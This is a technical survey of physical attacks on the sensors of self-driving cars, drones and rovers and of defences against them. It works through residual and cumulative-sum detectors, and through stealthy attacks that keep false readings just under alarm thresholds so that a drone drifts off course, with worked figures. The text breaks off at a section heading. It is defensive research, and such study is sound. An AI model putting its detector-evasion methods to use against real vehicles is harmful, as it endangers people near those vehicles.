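# Defending autonomous vehicles and robots against physical attacks on their sensors

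## How physical attacks reach an autonomous system, and how defences are judged

Self-driving cars, drones and many robots steer by what their sensors report. A physical-layer attack falsifies that report from outside. The attacker manipulates what a sensor measures, by acting on the world or on the signal that reaches the sensor, and leaves the software and the network alone: a radio transmitter imitates navigation satellites, a loudspeaker shakes a gyroscope, a sticker changes what a vision model makes of a road sign. Most of the research assumes, as do Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, that the attacker cannot alter the vehicle's settings or install anything on it. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the label security researchers give to surveys that put a scattered literature in order. Several of the works below carry it in their titles.)

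Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it registers as real, while jamming drowns the true signal in noise. Jamming gives the attacker little control over what happens next, and a blinded sensor is fairly easy to notice. Spoofing is harder to deal with because the sensor's output is plausible but wrong, so everything downstream keeps working normally with bad data.

### From the sensor to the steering

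A self-driving car and a small delivery drone run roughly the same chain of software, as *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) shows in a survey of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects. Localisation estimates where the vehicle is. Prediction extrapolates where other road users are heading, planning picks a path, and control converts it into steering and braking for a car, or motor speeds for a drone.

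The car and the drone depend on different parts of this chain. The car must locate itself to within a lane, so it combines several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion) and usually compares the result with a detailed map. It also tracks each nearby vehicle from one frame to the next. The drone encounters less traffic, and its more urgent task is staying upright. In PX4, a widely used open-source flight controller, the innermost control loop runs about 400 times a second on inertial data, while a slower loop follows the route. A false inertial reading can therefore reach the motors within milliseconds, whereas a false object in front of the car must pass through several stages of processing before it can affect the car's motion.

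Each sensor has its own way of being wrong:

- Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) computes a position from the timing of signals from several satellites. Ordinary GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock onto a stronger counterfeit and compute whatever position it implies.
- An inertial measurement unit, or IMU, contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, tiny mechanical structures that register acceleration and rate of turn. Sound near their resonant frequency makes them vibrate, and the chip reports the vibration as motion.
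- A camera supplies images in which a neural network finds cars, people and signs. Strong light can distort the image. An adversarial patch, a printed or projected pattern optimised to make the vision model err, needs no distortion at all: the camera records it faithfully and the model misreads it.
- LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses, and one scan yields a set of 3D points, the point cloud. A foreign pulse that arrives at the right moment passes for an echo and puts a point where there is nothing.
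- Radar does a similar job with radio waves. It gives a coarser picture but works in fog and rain and measures speed directly. It accepts imitated echoes, which can carry a false distance or a false speed.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish between out-of-band and in-band attacks, which call for different defences. Sound acting on a gyroscope is out-of-band because the gyroscope was not designed to respond to sound, and shielding or filtering can keep at least some of it out. A laser pulse aimed at a LiDAR is in-band because it is the kind of signal the sensor is built to receive. A shield against the pulse would also block the true echoes, so the defender has to find some other feature that distinguishes the real signal from the false one.

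### Following a false reading down the chain

Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its own state or surroundings, and a failure occurs when errors grow until they break a safety or mission requirement. Many faults never become failures, so a wrong sensor reading does not necessarily lead to an accident.

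Zhang and colleagues built the System Error Propagation Graph to address this question. Its nodes are attacks, internal errors and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one node to lead to the next. An arrow can also start from several nodes, as when a system that combines camera and LiDAR data misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do.

Each error has attributes, graded coarsely from low to high. *Precision* is how exactly the attacker controls the error. *Continuity* is how long the error lasts, from low if it appears in a single frame to high if it recurs reliably in every frame. *Intensity* is the error's size compared with ordinary sensor faults, and a low-intensity error is indistinguishable from such a fault. The graph also records whether the target is moving and how far from it the error appears.

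An attacker might inject false points into the LiDAR of the car on the motorway to make it brake for a vehicle that does not exist. Zhang and colleagues describe two routes for this attack. In the shorter one, the object detector reports a car directly ahead and the planner brakes. This tends to fail at the detection step, because a real car at close range returns a dense cloud of points and an attacker can inject only a limited number. Faking an object within five metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors.

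The longer route starts with a ghost further away, where a sparse cluster of points is enough to create one. As the ghost moves, the tracker links its appearances into one track, the predictor extends that track into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid a collision predicted moments ahead. The tracker and predictor normally smooth out errors, but here they make one worse, so the car reacts to a distant ghost as if it were near.

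The system can still reject a ghost object at several stages. If the camera shows an empty lane, the fusion software will drop the object unless it lets LiDAR data override camera data. If the object appears only intermittently, the tracker may never confirm it. Assuming independent frames, which real ones are not, an attack that works in 90 percent of frames would succeed in ten consecutive frames roughly 35 percent of the time, and one that works in half of them about once in a thousand tries. Routine engineering choices can also interfere with an attack. Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths an object's path before predicting its motion and may skip prediction for an object that is hardly moving. According to Zhang and colleagues, this would defeat a published attack in which small errors about a parked car lead to a false prediction.

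Errors in the car's estimate of its own position are worse, because perception, prediction and planning all use it. In a small demonstration on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues shifted this estimate by less than a metre. Every other vehicle then appeared displaced, and in the one case they present, the predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car, even though perception and tracking had worked correctly. This single case doesn't show how often such a failure would happen.

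A tone can destabilise the drone by making its gyroscope vibrate. The estimator then registers a rotation that never took place, and the controller tries to correct it. Xiao and colleagues explain that fast oscillations mostly die out because a feedback loop responds to them much as it does to gusts of wind. A steady false reading builds up, because a gyroscope measures the rate of turn and the software adds up rates to get an angle. A constant error *b* in the rate therefore becomes an error of *b* × *t* in the angle after time *t*. An uncorrected error of one degree per second becomes sixty degrees after a minute.

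Xu and colleagues describe seven routes an attack can take through the loop, two of which require a second pass. In one of these, false inertial data triggers the camera's motion compensation when there is no motion to compensate for. This blurs the image, and the vision model then misclassifies the objects in it. A defender who monitored only the camera would be checking one step after the attack entered the system.

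The graph is a thinking aid that shows where an attack might fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Two experts drew each version by hand and reconciled their differences. When 15 specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, at least 90 percent rated them correct or largely correct on every point, but only 53 percent were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. The graphs also assume that a system has separate modules. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in physical AI systems, notes that end-to-end models now drive much high-level robot behaviour. These models may have no separate tracker or planner that could stop a false reading.

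### What a defence can do

A defence can stop the false signal at the sensor, detect that something is wrong, or help the machine recover, which means keeping it safe or on its task after an alarm. Zhang and colleagues instead sort the literature into seven classes, based on where in the chain each defence acts.

| Class of defence | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and raw signals | A LiDAR varies the timing of its pulses, so that a forger cannot easily match them | Protects one type of sensor; stronger spoofers may adapt |
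| Fusion for perception | The camera still shows a car that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR data | A well-designed attack can bias the combined result |
| Fusion for localisation | Inertial and LiDAR data hold the position steady when GNSS jumps | The same |
| More robust AI models | Developers train a detector on attacked images | Many of these methods come without guarantees |
| Consistency checks | A solid car blocks the laser and leaves a shadow in the point cloud; a ghost may not | Work best outdoors, where the surroundings offer many cross-checks |
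| Control software | A monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour with written safety rules and corrects violations | Catches large or persistent deviations better than subtle ones |
| Collaboration | Many receivers cross-check one another's GPS positions | Depends on good communication and on whom to trust |

A consistency check, in the fifth row, is any test of whether readings agree with each other, with earlier readings or with physical laws. Defences in the first row mostly aim to stop the signal, and those in the fifth mostly aim to detect it. Control software may both detect an attack and recover from it. Fusion and robust models fit the three jobs less neatly because they often just reduce how much a false reading counts, without raising an alarm. That is useful while it works, but nobody learns of the attack.

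Recovery gets the least attention in purely digital security. Feng and colleagues treat it as separate from robustness because physical actions are usually irreversible. They define recoverability as the ability to detect, isolate and compensate for faults while the system is running, and propose to measure it by injecting faults and recording how often the fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. Recovery time matters because a drone that detects an attack in flight cannot go offline for an hour, as a server can, and still needs an estimate of which way is up.

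Bulusu argues that no single mechanism defends against every attack, and the table supports this. A controller that tolerates noise may still fail when messages are delayed, and software that guards the program's execution does not protect against counterfeit satellite signals.

### Alarms, false alarms and success rates

Many detectors compare a sensor's reading with a predicted one. In Bulusu's notation, leaving out the noise terms, the vehicle's next state follows from its present state and the command it has just received, *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), and each state determines a measurement, *y*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ). Given *f* and *h*, software can predict the sensor's next reading. The residual is the actual reading minus that prediction. If the drone's motors have been pushing it north at five metres a second and GNSS reports that it has moved fifty metres east in one second, the residual is large.

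Residuals are never quite zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate, so the designer sets an alarm threshold and ignores anything below it. Even if few checks produce a false alarm, meaning an alarm when there is no attack, false alarms can be frequent. A detector that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of a thousand will do so every 100 seconds on average. If each alarm makes the car stop on the motorway, the defence creates more danger than most attacks would.

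Raising the threshold fixes that but allows stealthy attacks, which are small or consistent enough that the detector raises no alarm. Suppose the threshold for a position residual is one metre, and the attacker shifts the false GNSS position by half a metre every second. If the estimator accepts each shift, its next prediction starts from the corrupted position and the residual stays at half a metre. After a minute the vehicle is thirty metres off and no alarm has sounded. This is a worst case, because other sensors would normally pull the estimate back. But several published GPS attacks use this kind of slow drift to get past Kalman filters, the standard algorithms that blend a prediction with a measurement based on how uncertain each is.

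The basic measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which it reaches its stated goal. The goal has to be named every time, because "90 percent" might mean that a vision model misread a stop sign in 90 percent of camera frames, or that a car drove past the sign in nine runs out of ten. The first does not imply the second, since the car's camera captures many frames on the way to the junction, its tracker may retain the sign from earlier frames, and its map may already contain it. Xu and colleagues therefore separate perception-level attacks, which fool one function, from vehicle-level attacks, which change what the vehicle does.

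An end-to-end test checks whether the whole vehicle or robot behaves unsafely. Such tests are expensive. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that most used simulators or recorded datasets, with only some of the attacks tried physically. A recording can be used to measure how often a detector errs, but it can't show how an attack would change the car's driving, because the route has already been driven. A simulator can show this, but its sensors are only as realistic as their programmers made them. Road tests avoid both problems but have others, including cost and safety rules. There is a similar shortage of evidence for defences, especially sensor fusion, which papers often recommend without testing whether it works, according to Khan and colleagues.

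### The attacker who knows the defence

All these numbers depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker designs the attack to get past the particular defence being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper on image classifiers, calls an attack adaptive if the attacker constructs it after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of the defence, and is limited only by the stated threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old test no longer counts and someone has to attack the new version.

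A description of an attack on sensors needs to state what the attacker knows, which may include the model that produces the predictions, the alarm threshold, or the weights of the neural network. A white-box attacker knows all of this, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only watch inputs and outputs. Random secrets are a special case. If a LiDAR chooses new random timing for its pulses each time, its maker can publish the whole design and the attacker still won't know the timing, unless someone finds a way to predict it or copy it quickly enough.

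The other is which sensors the attacker can reach. A check that compares GNSS with LiDAR and radar works well against someone who can forge only satellite signals. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which proposes such a check for cars that exchange radio messages, acknowledges that the check's design could let through an attacker who can also falsify the onboard sensors. More sensors help only if they fail separately. Xiao and colleagues note that different IMU models usually resonate at different frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to disturb them all. They also note that interference carried along a shared power cable can reach every redundant sensor at once.

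Testing a defence against known attacks is useful, but success is weak evidence that it will stop the next attacker, because the known attacks were designed by people who had never seen the defence. Machine learning research has already run into this problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen neural network defences published at leading conferences and got past all of them, in most cases reducing the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended one.

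Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no defence papers used adaptive testing in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, including almost all of the thirteen. They changed the standard for doing it well. Many of the failed evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without rethinking it for the new one. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than those in the original papers, relied on well-known tools, and had to be tuned by hand to each defence. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

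Reporting results one attack at a time can overstate a defence's reliability. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting the result of the best attack on each input instead. Suppose three attacks each defeat a defence in 30 percent of scenes, and never in the same scenes. Reported separately, they make the defence look 70 percent reliable, but an attacker who can choose the right one for each scene succeeds in 90 percent of scenes.

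The results for the thirteen defences may not fully apply to cars and drones. Those defences protected neural networks against an attacker who knew the model completely and controlled its input directly. A roadside attacker has to aim at a moving target in changing light and weather, usually without knowing exactly which sensors and software the vehicle carries. Zhang and colleagues doubt some published attacks on these grounds. One of them requires the victim's own LiDAR image, which a remote attacker is unlikely to get. A defence that fails against an attacker with complete knowledge in simulation may therefore still hold on the road. But this protection comes from the attacker's current difficulties rather than the defence, and better equipment or a leaked design can remove it.

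## Drones and rovers that check their sensors against a model of their own motion

A drone's flight software issues every motor command, so it can predict the next sensor reading and compute a residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. This check needs no extra hardware, which matters a lot on a small aircraft, and it also works for rovers and cars. Its protection depends on how well the software predicts the motion and how large a residual the designer allows before the software raises an alarm.

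### Control invariants

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, took the idea from software testing. In programming, an invariant is a property that should hold whenever a program runs, so a violation points to a bug or an intrusion. Similarly, a control invariant is an equation that relates a vehicle's commands to its movements, given its weight and shape, its control algorithm and the laws of motion. A tone that shakes a gyroscope violates this equation even though the program runs as written.

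The same equations describe the motion of all quadcopters (drones with four rotors). Thrust grows with the squares of the rotor speeds, drag grows with flight speed, and a difference in speed between opposite rotors tilts the aircraft. Only coefficients such as mass and arm length differ from one quadcopter to another. Control software varies more, and its source code may be unavailable, so Choi and colleagues modeled it as a textbook PID controller, which corrects an error based on its current size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They then recorded each vehicle on 20 missions and used a standard MATLAB tool for system identification, which finds the coefficients that best reproduce the recordings. For the IRIS+, a commercial quadcopter, the fit stopped improving after about five flights.

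The result is a pair of linear equations:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *Ax*ₖ + *Bu*ₖ and *y*ₖ = *Cx*ₖ + *Du*ₖ

Here *u* is the target, for instance the roll angle that the autopilot is asking for, *y* is the roll angle that the gyroscope data should show, and *x* is an internal state of three numbers. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* hold the fitted coefficients. Choi and colleagues spliced a short piece of monitoring code into the vehicle's main control loop, and on every pass it does the following:

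1. It advances the model by one step and obtains a predicted reading.
2. It computes the residual and squares it.
3. It adds the square to a running total and divides by the number of checks since the current time window opened.
4. It raises an alarm if this average exceeds a threshold. If the window ends without an alarm, the total returns to zero and the model restarts from the vehicle's measured state.

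Between restarts the model receives no sensor data, so a false reading cannot corrupt the prediction it is compared with. The check uses a window because the model only approximates the vehicle's motion and tends to lag or overshoot in a turn. Choi and colleagues set the window's length to the longest lag they found between prediction and recording in normal missions, and based the threshold on the largest error that built up in any window. For the roll angle of the IRIS+, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91. They give the threshold in degrees, but the published algorithm averages squared errors, so 91 would correspond to a steady error of about 9.5 degrees.

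The tests used eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, covering ground rovers and drones with four or six rotors. Four of the vehicles were real and the rest simulated. The attacks falsified inertial and GPS readings, replaced motor signals or corrupted the controller's settings. Extra code in the control program imitated the effect of each attack, so the tests did not use physical signals such as sound from a loudspeaker. The monitor caught every attack, on average 0.2 seconds after it began, and raised no false alarms in 20 new missions per vehicle. It slowed the control program by less than 2.3 percent.

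Detection took longer when the effect of an attack needed time to build up. The alarm came after 0.1 seconds when the IRIS+ received false roll readings, after 0.6 seconds when a rover received a false GPS position, and after 1.1 seconds when a sixfold change in a control setting made the drone increasingly unbalanced. The IRIS+ with the false roll readings crashed anyway, because the monitor only raises an alarm and leaves the response to other software.

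Most of these attacks were blatant. In a test of different attack sizes, the milder random attack set the roll reading anywhere within 36 degrees either side of level. A rover faced a subtler attack, in which its heading reading shifted to 30 degrees, then to zero, then to minus 30. The monitor still caught it, because the attacker did not know which way the rover was meant to go. The whole method assumes that the attacker lacks knowledge of at least one of the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings and its current manoeuvres.

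Choi and colleagues accept that an attacker who imitated the vehicle's behaviour closely enough could get past the monitor. They consider this hard, partly because the invariants are specific to the vehicle and its control software. When they used a model fitted to an IRIS+ to predict the behaviour of the same aircraft running different control software, the errors were obvious. This specificity is also a problem when a delivery drone drops its parcel, because the model no longer fits the lighter aircraft. Choi and colleagues suggest storing a separate model for each payload.

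### Better physics and a running total

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the linear model and the time window. A linear model describes a quadcopter well only near the conditions it was fitted to. When a drone tilts, the vertical share of its thrust falls with the cosine of the angle, so at 45 degrees it has lost 29 percent of its lift. A linear model fitted around level flight predicts no loss. Sharp turns therefore produce large residuals even without an attack, and the designer has to raise the threshold to allow for them.

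SAVIOR instead uses the full nonlinear equations. For a quadcopter, twelve equations track its position, velocity, angles and rates of rotation. System identification supplies the mass, moments of inertia, arm length, and thrust and drag factors. For a car, a simpler set of equations calculates speed, heading and position from the steering angle and acceleration.

An extended Kalman filter makes the predictions. An ordinary Kalman filter assumes linear equations, while the extended version computes a new linear approximation at every step, around the current estimate of the vehicle's state. After the software computes the residual *r*, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading. This correction keeps the predictions accurate over a long flight, but it also lets every false reading affect the next prediction. Choi and colleagues' free-running model avoids this problem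 within a window.

In place of the window, SAVIOR keeps a cumulative sum for each sensor:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*)

The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit τ. The allowance *b* is a little larger than a typical residual, so in normal flight *S* keeps dropping back to zero. For example, if *b* is 0.3 metres, τ is 3 metres and the software checks ten times a second, a gust that causes a single residual of 2 metres raises *S* to 1.7 metres, after which it falls back to zero. A false position that keeps the residual at 0.8 metres adds 0.5 metres at every check and sets off the alarm at the seventh, after 0.7 seconds. Because the detector does not reset *S* at the end of a fixed window, an attacker gains nothing by spreading an attack across two windows.

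Quinonez and colleagues ran the detector on an Intel Aero drone, on a small autonomous car built on a radio-controlled rally chassis, and in a flight simulator. They too produced the attacks in software. The detector caught a false GPS position on the drone within 0.2 seconds, and a false camera image that moved the car's lane marking by half a metre in 0.1 seconds.

They built their own version of the linear detector with a three-second window and attacked the drone's gyroscope with constant biases. SAVIOR caught nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2 percent, while the linear detector had a rate of around 40 percent when tuned to catch nearly all of them. Tests on the car gave similar results.

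This result differs from the clean record that Choi and colleagues reported because the two tests measured different things. Choi and colleagues set the threshold above every error they had seen in normal missions and then launched large attacks. The 40 percent figure comes from lowering the threshold far enough to catch weaker attacks. The rebuilt detector also used a linear Kalman filter that takes in every reading, whereas the original model runs without them until the window ends.

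SAVIOR's equations do not account for wind, so when a gust pushes the drone and the controller pushes back, the motor commands do not produce the movement the filter predicts. There was no significant wind during the real flights, but a sudden increase in wind caused false alarms in simulation. Adding measurements from a simulated wind sensor to the model helped prevent them, but a real drone would have to carry an extra sensor, whose readings an attacker might also try to falsify.

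### Staying below the limit

A better model reduces the disagreement between predicted and measured motion that a detector has to tolerate, but can't remove it. Quinonez and colleagues point out that a drone would not need sensors if its software could predict its motion perfectly. The sensors correct for everything the model leaves out, and an attacker can avoid detection by keeping false readings within the disagreement the detector tolerates.

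In an idealised, noise-free example, a drone's navigation filter corrects its position estimate by a tenth of each residual (a fixed gain of 0.1), ten times a second, and the cumulative-sum detector has an allowance *b* of 0.3 metres. The attacker keeps the false GNSS position exactly 0.3 metres east of whatever the filter predicts. At each check the sum gains 0.3 and loses 0.3, so it stays at zero and never triggers an alarm, however low the limit τ. Each update moves the estimate east by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 metres, which is 0.3 metres a second or 18 metres a minute. The controller steers to keep the estimate on the planned route, so after a minute the real drone is 18 metres west of that route.

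The cumulative sum limits how far an attacker can shift the estimate without setting off the alarm. If the alarm stays silent for *n* checks, the residuals cannot add up to more than τ + *nb*, and with a gain of *L* the estimate cannot have drifted by more than *L*(τ + *nb*). With τ at 3 metres, the limit after one minute is 0.1 × (3 + 600 × 0.3) = 18.3 metres. Almost all of this comes from *b*, so halving *b* would nearly halve the limit, but *b* has to stay above the residuals that noise and gusts cause, or the sum will climb in normal flight. The attacker also needs to know what the filter is about to predict, and on a real drone other sensors would pull the estimate back.

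Quinonez and colleagues tried this kind of attack on both detectors, calculating the false readings that would hold each detector's alarm statistic at its limit. A 20-second attack on the altitude reading crashed the drone with the linear detector. The drone with SAVIOR lost height slowly and returned to its altitude when the attack stopped. Stealthy attacks on the gyroscope and GPS also moved the drone under both detectors, but less far with SAVIOR. This is a fair adaptive test because each detector faced an attack designed for it. In another trial, SAVIOR took under 0.1 seconds to catch a gyroscope attack that the linear detector had missed, but that attack was designed against the linear detector, so the result is little evidence of SAVIOR's weak points.

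Other researchers had already shown that the linear detectors were open to such attacks. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, attacked vehicles protected by control invariants and by a detector that compares Kalman filter residuals with a threshold over a window. After observing typically five to seven missions, the attacker could work out the vehicle's motion model, the threshold and the length of the window. Dash and colleagues then used this knowledge in three ways:

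- **False data.** Small errors in the sensor readings, always below the threshold, pushed a drone more than 100 metres off course on a five-kilometre mission.
- **Delay.** Holding up the gyroscope readings now and then made the controller act on old data. Each delay was too short to build up a suspicious error within one window, but the delays made rover missions more than 50 percent longer.
- **Mode switch.** The models predict poorly when a drone changes from level flight to landing, so the designer has to set a generous threshold to cover that moment. False data injected just then can be much larger, and it can make the drone climb when it should descend or hit the ground hard enough to crash.

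*Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) extended the work to eight systems, three of them real vehicles. The largest deviation rose to more than 160 metres over five kilometres, which a detector can miss because it amounts to flying less than two degrees off course. The delays lengthened rover missions by more than 65 percent and drone missions by more than 30 percent.

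Some of these attacks require more than physical interference with the sensors. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker who can disturb sensors with sound, observe the vehicle's control inputs and outputs, read its program and replace some of its software libraries. The mode-switch attack, as they describe it, relies on malicious code that overwrites motor commands during landing. The false-data attack is the closest to a physical one, since a GPS spoofer could in principle produce the same slow drift. The experiments show that the detectors would miss this drift, but not whether sound or radio signals could control the error precisely enough to produce it.

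### Scoring a detector by the damage it allows

The usual way to compare detectors is to plot the share of attacks detected against the rate of false alarms. This doesn't work for stealthy attacks, because they are designed not to set off the detector and the share detected is always zero. Urbina, Giraldo, Cárdenas and colleagues proposed an alternative for industrial plants in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). They score a detector by the most damage an attacker can do without setting it off, and plot this against the average time between false alarms.

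In the example above, an allowance of 0.3 metres lets an attacker move the drone 18 metres in a minute, while an allowance of 0.1 metres would limit this to about 6 metres. The smaller allowance is better only if the operator can tolerate the extra false alarms, and the plot shows this trade-off. It also prevents researchers from making a detector look good by reporting a high detection rate for obvious attacks. Quinonez and colleagues applied the measure to attacks on the pitch gyroscope, defining damage as the greatest displacement within 35 seconds. SAVIOR allowed less displacement than the linear detector.

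The score is only as reliable as the search for the worst attack. For a cumulative sum, a formula gives the largest false reading that stays under the limit. But the result also depends on which sensors the attacker controls, and Quinonez and colleagues exclude an attacker who can falsify every sensor and actuator at once. The harm from a given distance also depends on the surroundings, since eighteen metres may not matter over farmland but two could be too many beside a building.

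### Probing with movements the attacker can't predict

All these detectors are passive and only check whether the readings disagree with the model. The vehicle can instead make small movements that the attacker doesn't know about and check that they show up in the readings. To counter imitation attacks, Choi and colleagues suggested a similar self-test in which the vehicle briefly switches to other control settings and makes a few manoeuvres.

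Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had developed the principle in control theory in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later plays them back. Because the readings were genuine when recorded, a machine in steady operation will detect nothing wrong with them. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal *d* to the normal control input *u*\*, so that the machine receives *u* = *u*\* + *d*. Live readings then contain the machine's response to the current random signal, and a recording can be detected because it contains the response to an old one. The random signal became known as a physical watermark.

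The watermark keeps the machine from following its intended path as closely as it could. A stronger watermark is detected sooner but disturbs the motion more. If a hovering drone accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared for one second, it moves 10 centimetres in that time. A GNSS receiver with an error of half a metre can't reliably measure one such movement, so the detector has to look for the pattern over many of them.

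In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (September 2026) proposed choosing the movements by calculation. Their method divides the sensors into trusted and suspect groups. In their simulated drone, the IMU and barometer are trusted, while GNSS and LiDAR, which both supply position, are suspect. The software uses the trusted readings, the motion model and fixed bounds on the noise to calculate every state the drone could be in, and then the full range of genuine readings that GNSS and LiDAR could return.

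The software stores this range as a zonotope, a symmetrical, flat-sided shape with as many dimensions as there are quantities. It has a centre *c* and a matrix *H* of directions in which it can stretch, and it contains all points *c* + *Hz* where each component of *z* lies between −1 and 1. Computers can move, stretch and add such shapes with little computation. A second zonotope contains the readings that would be produced by an attacker who knows the motion model, the controller and the alarm threshold, but computes the drone's movements without the extra input *d*. At each step an optimiser picks a *d*, within a set limit, that drives the two shapes further apart. Once they no longer overlap, a forgery that follows the attacker's calculation must fall outside the genuine range, and the software marks that sensor as attacked. Genuine readings always stay within the range if the model and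 the noise bounds are right.

In the simulation, a simultaneous attack on GNSS and LiDAR pulled the drone visibly off its path for 100 seconds without triggering a standard residual detector. With probing, the software detected the stronger of two attacks after 0.7 seconds on GNSS and 1.4 seconds on LiDAR. Detecting the weaker attack took 1.7 seconds on GNSS and 4.6 seconds on LiDAR, the latter close to the five-second limit Tian and colleagues had set. Weaker attacks therefore go undetected for longer, but they do less damage during that time.

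Tian and colleagues allowed probing accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared along each axis, about a fifth of gravity, whereas the drone's circular route needed a sideways acceleration of only about 0.13 metres per second squared. In their simulation, the drone also began probing when the attack began, on the grounds that the detector's output looked suspicious. If an attack left no trace, the drone would have no such cue and would have to probe at regular intervals, using energy and losing accuracy each time.

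The trusted sensors are another weak point, since loud sound can disturb an IMU. The simulated IMU was also better than a real one because it reported velocity directly, with a small error that never grew. Velocity computed from real accelerometer readings slowly drifts. The method further assumes that the attacker doesn't find out about the extra movements. An attacker who tracked the drone with a camera or radar could, if quick enough, copy them into the forged signal.

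### An attack learned from recordings

The attacks described so far require a model of the vehicle, which the attacker either has at the start or works out. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (October 2026), ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed showed that recordings of normal driving can be enough. They trained a neural network to produce false readings as far as possible from the truth but close to what a second network, trained on the same recordings, predicted. A third network compared the false readings with real driving data and penalised any difference in the overall pattern, including how the attacked sensor's readings varied with those of the other sensors. The attacker never needed the equations of motion, the filter settings or the alarm threshold.

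They tried the attack on a simulated light electric vehicle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, falsifying the sensor that reports its position in the lane. The vehicle strayed up to 2.51 metres sideways and spent 3.4 seconds outside its corridor, which extended 0.9 metres to either side. The residual detector raised alarms in 0.7 percent of checks during the attack, slightly less often than in normal driving. In another test, they connected real vehicle electronics to a simulated truck under cruise control. The attack pushed the truck's speed almost 8 kilometres an hour away from normal, again without exceeding the detector's usual alarm rate.

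ud din and colleagues also prove a general version of the drift in the example above. A small constant bias in the residual has a limited effect on any quantity that settles back by itself, as a car's speed does when drag slows it down. It has an unlimited effect on a quantity like position, because nothing in the physics returns a vehicle to where it was. To exploit this the attacker has to keep track of the error built up so far. When they removed the network's memory, the detector raised alarms in 66 percent of checks.

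The attack doesn't need a model, but it does need access to the vehicle's internal network. Ud din and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and overwrite data frames, the messages that carry sensor readings over that network, and can record them at length beforehand. This is a network intrusion, not a physical-layer attack. An attacker using a GPS spoofer or a loudspeaker can't directly see the resulting readings. The experiments don't show that anyone could produce such finely shaped errors with radio waves or sound.

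Access to the frames would probably also weaken the case for watermarking. A watermark exposes a forged signal that replaces the genuine one, because the forgery lacks the vehicle's response to the secret input. An attacker who reads the genuine values and shifts them slightly preserves most of that response. Comparison with other sensors looks more promising. Ud din and colleagues tested five intrusion detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The two that monitored only the attacked sensor flagged 0.1 percent of the false readings. The three that monitored several sensors together flagged between 23 and 28 percent, because the car's real movement away from the lane centre showed up in the other readings. These three still missed most of the false readings, but they raised alarms at more than twenty times the normal rate, so a monitor that counted alarms over a second or two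 might well detect the attack.

Cryptographically authenticating the messages would protect against this attack, because the attacker could no longer overwrite a frame unnoticed. It would not help against a loudspeaker or a false satellite signal, which make the reading wrong before the sensor sends it.

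## Keeping a drone on its mission after an attack is detected

An alarm from a detector such as SAVIOR doesn't by itself keep a drone safe. Many drones respond by landing wherever they are, which may be on a road or in a lake, and landing may be exactly what the attacker wants. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) cites Iran's claim that it used a cyber-attack to force down an American RQ-170 drone. It also describes a similar case in which false GPS signals make a drone's software overestimate its altitude, so the drone descends, as it would in an automatic landing.

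Flying on with false readings can be worse. Dash, Li and colleagues (2021), in *PID-Piper*, fed false GPS positions to a small drone in bursts of three to five seconds while it flew straight ahead. The position error never exceeded 0.2 metres, yet the drone's controller commanded roll angles between −10 and 20 degrees when the roll should have been almost zero. A PID controller is built to correct for brief disturbances such as noise and gusts, but an attack sustains the error, so the controller keeps correcting. The error also passes through a chain of calculations, from position to velocity to acceleration to angle, and these quantities are so closely linked that a small change in one disrupts the others.

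*Software-based realtime recovery from sensor attacks on robotic vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving each sensor a software backup, which uses a model fitted to the vehicle to predict the sensor's readings. If the predictions and readings differ too much, the vehicle switches to the predictions. This can prevent an immediate crash, but Dash and colleagues object that it leaves the vehicle in a holding state until a person steps in. When they rebuilt the method and attacked it in simulation, the vehicles completed 4 of 30 missions and crashed or stalled in 11.

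### A second controller that takes over

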